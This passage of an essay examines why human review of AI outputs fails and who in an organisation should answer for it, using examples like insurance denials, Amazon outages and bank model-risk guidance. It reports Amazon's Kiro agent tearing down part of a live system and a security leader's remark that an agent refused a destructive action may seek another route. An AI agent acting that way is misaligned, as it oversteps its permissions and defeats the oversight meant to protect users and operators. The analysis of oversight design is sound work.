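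European airports instead limit how long screeners look at X-ray images, normally to 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes of something else. Such breaks suit tasks where attention fades, as it may have for Anthropic's testers, who rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Neither rule comes from research on AI, so the right numbers for reviewing a language model's output could be very different.

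Limiting reviewers' workloads can be very expensive. An organisation that produces 2,000 AI outputs a day and allows five minutes to review each one needs almost 24 reviewers working seven hours a day. If it employs only three, it can either make them rush through every output or choose which ones they read.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports choosing which outputs people review, because its best arrangement gave people only the statements on which GPT-4o was unsure. The same approach might work for the organisation with 2,000 outputs. Suppose that 40 of them are wrong, and that the AI marks 200 as uncertain, including 24 of the wrong ones. Three reviewers could read all 200 in under 17 hours of combined work. If they caught 80% of the 24 errors, they would find about 19.

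If the reviewers spread the same 17 hours over all 2,000 outputs, they would have 30 seconds for each one. They would then have to catch 48% of the errors to do as well as they would with the smaller pile. They might manage that if the errors were obvious, but not if they had to read a medical file. Errors are also more common in the smaller pile, at 12% of outputs instead of 2%, which should help the reviewers stay alert.

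The weakness of this approach is that nobody reads the other 1,800 outputs. They contain 16 errors in the example, and could contain many more if the AI malfunctioned but still reported high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of them each day would take about eight more hours and normally find about one error. If a fault raised their error rate to 10%, the sample would contain about ten errors, and someone should notice the problem on the first day.

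This would detect the malfunction in the heart-sound trial better than relying on the physicians, who each saw only 40 recordings. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice such failures, because they can track results across many cases while a physician is busy with one patient.

### Making the work less tedious

A better interface can make reviewing more bearable, which might help reviewers keep doing it well. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week, on top of their normal teaching, the tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations and comment on the AI's behaviour.

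The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed about what counted as a good answer from the assistant, since nobody had told them exactly how it should behave.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface to let tutors filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students directly and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

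The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes. But they still could not tell whether their comments made a difference, because the assistant did not change in response to them, apart from that single rewrite. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot solve this problem. A reviewer needs to see that the system, or the people it affects, benefited from her correction.

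The study describes how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Some of the popular features could lead tutors to catch fewer. Several tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, which makes a serious mistake in a dull conversation less likely to reach a human. An organisation could reduce this risk and still give reviewers some choice by assigning some conversations at random and letting reviewers choose the rest.

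Telling reviewers what happened to their corrections would take little effort. An insurer, for example, might tell a doctor that the patient whose denial she overturned had received the treatment. But an insurer that wanted fewer overrides would have little reason to do this.

### How to tell whether review is real

The most informative measure is the detection rate. An organisation can estimate it by planting errors or by having an expert re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected outputs. Re-examination finds errors the AI makes in practice, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. But when errors are rare, the expert has to read many outputs. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 20 errors.

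Time per case is much easier to collect, but it can only identify reviews that were too short. A reviewer who takes five seconds to approve a file that needs at least two minutes to read didn't read it, but one who takes two minutes may still have paid little attention, like the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot. The share of files approved in less than a plausible minimum reading time is more useful than the average time, which can mislead. For example, if a reviewer approves ninety files in five seconds each and spends 20 minutes on each of ten others, the average is about two minutes a file.

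The quality of overrides matters because a reviewer can also do harm. Consider two reviewers who each handle 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and whose rejections always reverse the AI's answer:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors left after review | 8 | 32 |

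Both have an override rate of 2%, but Reviewer A removes more than half of the AI's errors while Reviewer B leaves more than there were at the start. In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of right outputs that she rejects by mistake, review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

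If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of them, she does more harm than good when *f*, the share of right outputs she rejects, exceeds about 1.6%. This limit falls as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is 0.4%. An organisation can accept a higher *f* when a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary rejection, as with a dangerous command, but it should make that choice deliberately.

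Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for the results of review. People and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people working unaided. The heart-sound trial shows why both are worth measuring. In the first block, the physicians were less accurate than the AI they were supposed to correct. Once the AI began to fail, they outperformed it, so a hospital that compared them only with the AI would have concluded that its safeguard was working. But they did worse than physicians who had not yet seen the AI's answer. To detect this, a hospital would need to keep giving its physicians some cases without the AI.

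## Who inside an organisation should answer for failed review?

People should answer for the parts of review they control. The manager who sets the caseload should answer for whether reviewers have time to read, and a reviewer should answer for how she uses that time. One senior executive should also answer for whether the parts work together, because the review can fail even when everyone does a passable job.

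The law often makes the company pay, but that does not settle which of its staff must explain the failure and fix it. Many organisations do not assign this responsibility, so it falls to the reviewer by default because her name is on the decision.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in an article about government officials. Human review of AI has the same problem. A procurement team picks the system, perhaps relying on the seller's accuracy figures. Engineers decide what appears on the reviewer's screen, managers decide how many cases she gets, and she decides how closely to check each one.

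Suppose a reviewer with a full file and plenty of time would catch 80% of errors. The procurement team buys a system whose errors are unusually hard to spot, the engineers put the file behind a slow link, and the managers shorten the time for each case. If each decision cuts the share of errors caught by 30%, the reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 27%. Each group can truthfully say that the other two caused most of the damage. No group can repair the review alone, because reversing one decision would raise the figure only to 39%.

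The numbers are illustrative. The groups may also know too little about each other's work to see the problem. The managers may never have used the slow link, and the engineers may not know the caseload. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to assign oversight explicitly, on at least three levels. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

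### What is the reviewer there to do?

It is hard to say what a reviewer should answer for without knowing why the organisation wants her there. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a human can play:

- correcting the system's errors and biases, or adapting its output to an unusual situation
- taking over or stopping the system in an emergency
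- giving reasons for a decision, which makes it more legitimate
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects
- absorbing liability or blame
- standing in as proof that somebody has dealt with the risk
- slowing the process down
- keeping a job in human hands
- helping people to use the system.

A person can fill several of these roles without checking anything. A doctor who signs fifty insurance denials without reading them still gives the public someone to blame, and her signature makes the insurer look careful. The roles can also conflict, so an employer that wants a reviewer to slow the process down should not score her on speed.

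Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to specify the role they intend the human to play and to provide what that role requires. Employers could also specify the role in a job description. If an insurer writes that a doctor is there to correct errors, it will find it hard to justify withholding the patient's file from her. But an insurer that mainly wants someone to absorb liability is unlikely to state that in the job description.

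### A named owner

One answer to the problem of many hands is to choose a single person who cannot shift the blame to anyone else. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group gave companies that use AI agents this advice: "Name a human accountable for every decision." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of the 29 experts they consulted agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. A named owner has a reason to find out about the slow link before something goes wrong, and a regulator knows whom to question afterwards.

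It is much easier to name someone as responsible for a decision than to give her control over it. SmarterArticles also describes interviews that Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee conducted with 16 American workers. In some of the jobs, the AI in effect made the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The researchers call these workers "explainers-of-record". One said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The researchers chose the 16 for contrast, so the interviews do not show how common such jobs are.

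This objection is weaker when the owner is senior. British banks must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure there. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, one of those regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. Abarca could have demanded better evidence from the supplier, whereas a loan officer usually cannot demand anything from the software's maker.

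### The reviewer's managers

There is a good case for holding line managers responsible, since they usually set the caseload, targets and training. They can also act quickly, for example by halving quotas the day after they learn that staff are signing files unread.

The reviewers' manager may also have a quota. If an executive gives her six doctors and 20,000 claims a month, the doctors have less than three minutes per claim on average, however she organises the work. Blaming her for the result would move the moral crumple zone up one level, because she would be held responsible for something she had little control over.

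Managers who answer for failed review have a reason not to detect it. A low detection rate on errors planted to test reviewers reflects badly on the manager, who may then plant easy errors or stop planting them. Someone other than the manager therefore has to measure the detection rate.

### An independent risk function

Banks have dealt with a related problem for years because they use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. American regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of these models in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which experts look for a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The experts need technical skill, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to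 get changes made.

The regulators also recommend that banks specify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. Internal auditors judge whether those people are doing the work rigorously, and generally do not repeat it themselves.

The same division would suit human review. A team outside the claims department could plant errors and recheck decisions, and it would gain nothing from a flattering result. But it usually could not give reviewers more time or better screens when it discovered a failure. Managers may also look less carefully once another team is checking, as some inspectors in Cymek's experiments did when they could see a partner's marks.

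The banking guidance has become a weaker model for this since April. Regulators now say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, they also removed the explicit expectations of bank boards. This weakens accountability, because a risk team gets much of its standing from directors who have to listen to it.

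More importantly, the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out simple rule-based software, so a list like Cigna's PXDX would fall outside it even if a bank used one. Still, the regulators tell banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on how banks use AI.

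Other documents have begun to fill the gap. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for national bank examiners, with sections on human-in-the-loop controls, accountability and independent challenge. Examiners could use either document to ask a bank for its reviewers' detection rate.

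### The institution as a whole

An institution controls everything a reviewer needs from her employer, and it can afford to compensate victims. Holding it responsible also avoids having to find one culprit among the many people involved.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes the best-known argument for this approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency with an unreliable risk score can tell its critics that an official always makes the final decision, and the company that sold the score can say the same.

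Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. At present, the people harmed usually have to prove afterwards that review failed, as Cigna's patients are trying to do in court.

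His proposal is persuasive for decisions such as bail or welfare, but evidence gathered before launch can go out of date. An agency might test its reviewers on twenty cases a day, win approval, and give them two hundred a day the following year. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the workload or the software changed. Waiting for proof also does harm if the existing human process is worse than the algorithm. No elected body approves an insurer's software, although a state insurance regulator could ask for the same evidence.

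If only the institution answers for a failed review, shareholders pay the fine, while the executive who cut the review time may already have collected a bonus for doing so. Staff may also conclude that none of them in particular has to act. The company should compensate the victims, but named people should also have to explain what went wrong.

### Amazon's outages

Software companies have long used human review, commonly by having engineers check each other's changes before release. AI tools now help produce many of those changes, and two sets of outages at Amazon show how hard it can be to say who was responsible when a change goes wrong.

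In December 2025, a service that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending failed in one region for 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had torn down and replaced part of the live system, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

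That may be accurate, but it does not show who should answer. Somebody gave the role those permissions, and somebody let an AI agent use it. Amazon's remedy was mostly organisational. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems, though The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer.

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One on 5 March reportedly lost 6.3 million orders (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers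 were to discuss it.

Amazon disputes much of the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

The last part of this explanation is useful because it places fault on the company's systems as well as the engineer. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the rest, because the engineer followed a tool's wrong advice, which looks like a commission error. The tool was one cause but not the only one, since a colleague who had read the same wiki might have given the same advice. Whoever should have updated the wiki was also partly responsible.

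Reports also conflict about the sign-off Amazon then required. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Other reports, based on internal documents, describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The requirement seems to have covered important changes whether or not AI had helped with them. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the approach "controlled friction", which is close to the slowing-down role on Crootof's list.

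By June, Eric Brandwine, one of Amazon's security leaders, was publicly doubting that human approval works for AI agents. He said that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is consistent with his view. His doubts don't necessarily conflict with the March reset, because two careful reviews of an important change are much less tiring than hundreds of small approvals.

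Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even without approving each step, and Amazon's logs record that the agent acted on that person's behalf. Amazon also restricts what each agent is allowed to do, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone staying alert. The engineer deploying the agent is thus responsible at a point where she has real control, since she can narrow its permissions before it starts. However, she may not have chosen the agent, and Brandwine admits that an agent denied permission for a destructive action may try another way to do it. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, adds that Amazon sells AI agents and stands to gain if customers stop insisting on human approval.

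She may also have been under pressure to use AI. Engadget reports that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon closed in May. In an October memo to colleagues, published as *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a senior Amazon engineer wrote that measures such as AI use and the number of code changes were "deeply flawed" and could do harm if used as targets. But the memo also describes these measures as well correlated with results that matter, and lets managers keep using them with care.

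No public evidence shows that these targets caused either set of outages. But a target for AI use can increase the number of AI-assisted changes that need checking. In its public explanations, Amazon mentions only engineers, access settings and internal systems. The executives who set such targets should have to show that review can keep up with the added changes.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

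An organisation can only fix a failure it knows about, and the reviewer is often the first to know. The aviation industry learned the value of early reports from the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

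Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes and removed the names before sharing the lessons. Pilots can report more freely to NASA than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. The FAA generally will not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation that she reported to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation on her record may not get it.

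The system is an early example of what safety specialists call a just culture. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to spread the idea in healthcare, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Suppose three doctors approve the same wrong denial. The first reads the file but misses the mistake. Marx calls this human error, and would console her and look for ways to make such errors less likely. The second has got into the habit of skimming because everybody does and nothing has gone wrong. Marx calls this at-risk behaviour, and would coach her and remove whatever rewards the habit. The third has plenty of time but knowingly signs the batch unread so that she can leave early. Marx calls this reckless behaviour and would punish it.

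Managers can ask what another competent reviewer would have done in the same position, which safety specialists call the substitution test. If nine out of ten doctors would also have skimmed the file, punishing one will do little to protect the next patient. The test can excuse too much in a workplace where everyone has stopped reading, so the organisation should apply it to managers too. A manager who doubles the caseload after seeing proof that reviewers have no time to read the files is at least as reckless as the doctor who leaves early.

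The case for punishing individuals is still stronger in an insurance office than in a cockpit. A pilot who makes a serious mistake may die with her passengers, so she has a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment. A claims doctor does not share that risk when a patient goes without treatment. An organisation can also use talk of learning from mistakes to avoid consequences for anyone, which is unfair to the people it has harmed. Aviation became safer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, so its record does not prove that non-punitive reporting would work as well elsewhere.

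But punishment also discourages the most useful reports. If a reviewer admits that she has been approving files unread since her caseload doubled, her employer learns something it couldn't learn from an override rate. If she could lose her job for admitting this, she will probably keep quiet. A reasonable compromise is to protect people who promptly report errors, skipped checks and impossible workloads, and to punish those who skip checks they had time to make or who hide what they did. Similarly, when judges have penalised lawyers, they have often been more lenient with those who owned up.

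Amazon says it uses a process called Correction of Error to review operational incidents, whether or not they affected customers. In its account of the process, Amazon does not say whether engineers can be disciplined for what they disclose in these reviews, though that risk probably affects how much they disclose.

### A worked allocation for Cigna

Suppose an insurer like Cigna wanted its medical directors to review PXDX denials properly. It could divide the responsibility like this:

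| Task | Who controls it and answers for it | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting caseloads and targets | Head of the medical directors | Chief medical officer |
| Getting the patient's file onto the screen | Head of claims software | Chief medical officer |
| Measuring how many wrong denials doctors catch | Head of internal audit | The board |
| Stopping the system | Chief medical officer | The board |
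| Reading each file and deciding | The medical director who signs | Head of the medical directors |
| Making the whole arrangement work | Chief executive | The board and the state regulator |

The company itself would compensate patients, whoever made the mistake.

Cigna's doctors signed about 150,000 of these denials a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 12,500 hours, or about 75 full-time doctors. If the head of the medical directors has only 15 doctors, they can review about 30,000 a month. She should report this in writing and ask for more doctors or fewer cases. An executive who refuses both would then answer for the unread files in her place. This rule matters more than the job titles in the table because it holds the person who had the power to solve the problem responsible.

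The audit team could plant 100 wrong denials a month across all the doctors and make sure none reached a patient. Suppose the insurer's target was to catch 80% and the doctors caught 60. Their true detection rate would plausibly be between about 50% and 69%, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for missing the target. The chief medical officer would have to stop the system from issuing denials until the rate recovered, or justify to the board keeping it running. While it was stopped, the insurer would pay the claims or have doctors review them from scratch, so the insurer would bear the cost of the failure instead of its patients. Any medical director could also hold back a batch that arrived without files, and her scorecard would not be marked down for it.

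Nick van Terheyden's blood test is an example. If his file was missing from the screen, the head of claims software would have to explain why, and the doctor would answer only for signing instead of sending the case back. If she had the file and five minutes to read it but signed without looking, she would be the main person to answer. If she read it carefully but misjudged the case, the insurer would pay for the test, and she could report her mistake without fear of punishment.

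The board is the weak point, because wrongful denials can save an insurer money and its directors may not ask why doctors miss so many. A state regulator could require the insurer to report how many planted errors its doctors catch. The regulator would also have to recheck some of the denials itself, because the insurer could plant errors that are easy to catch.
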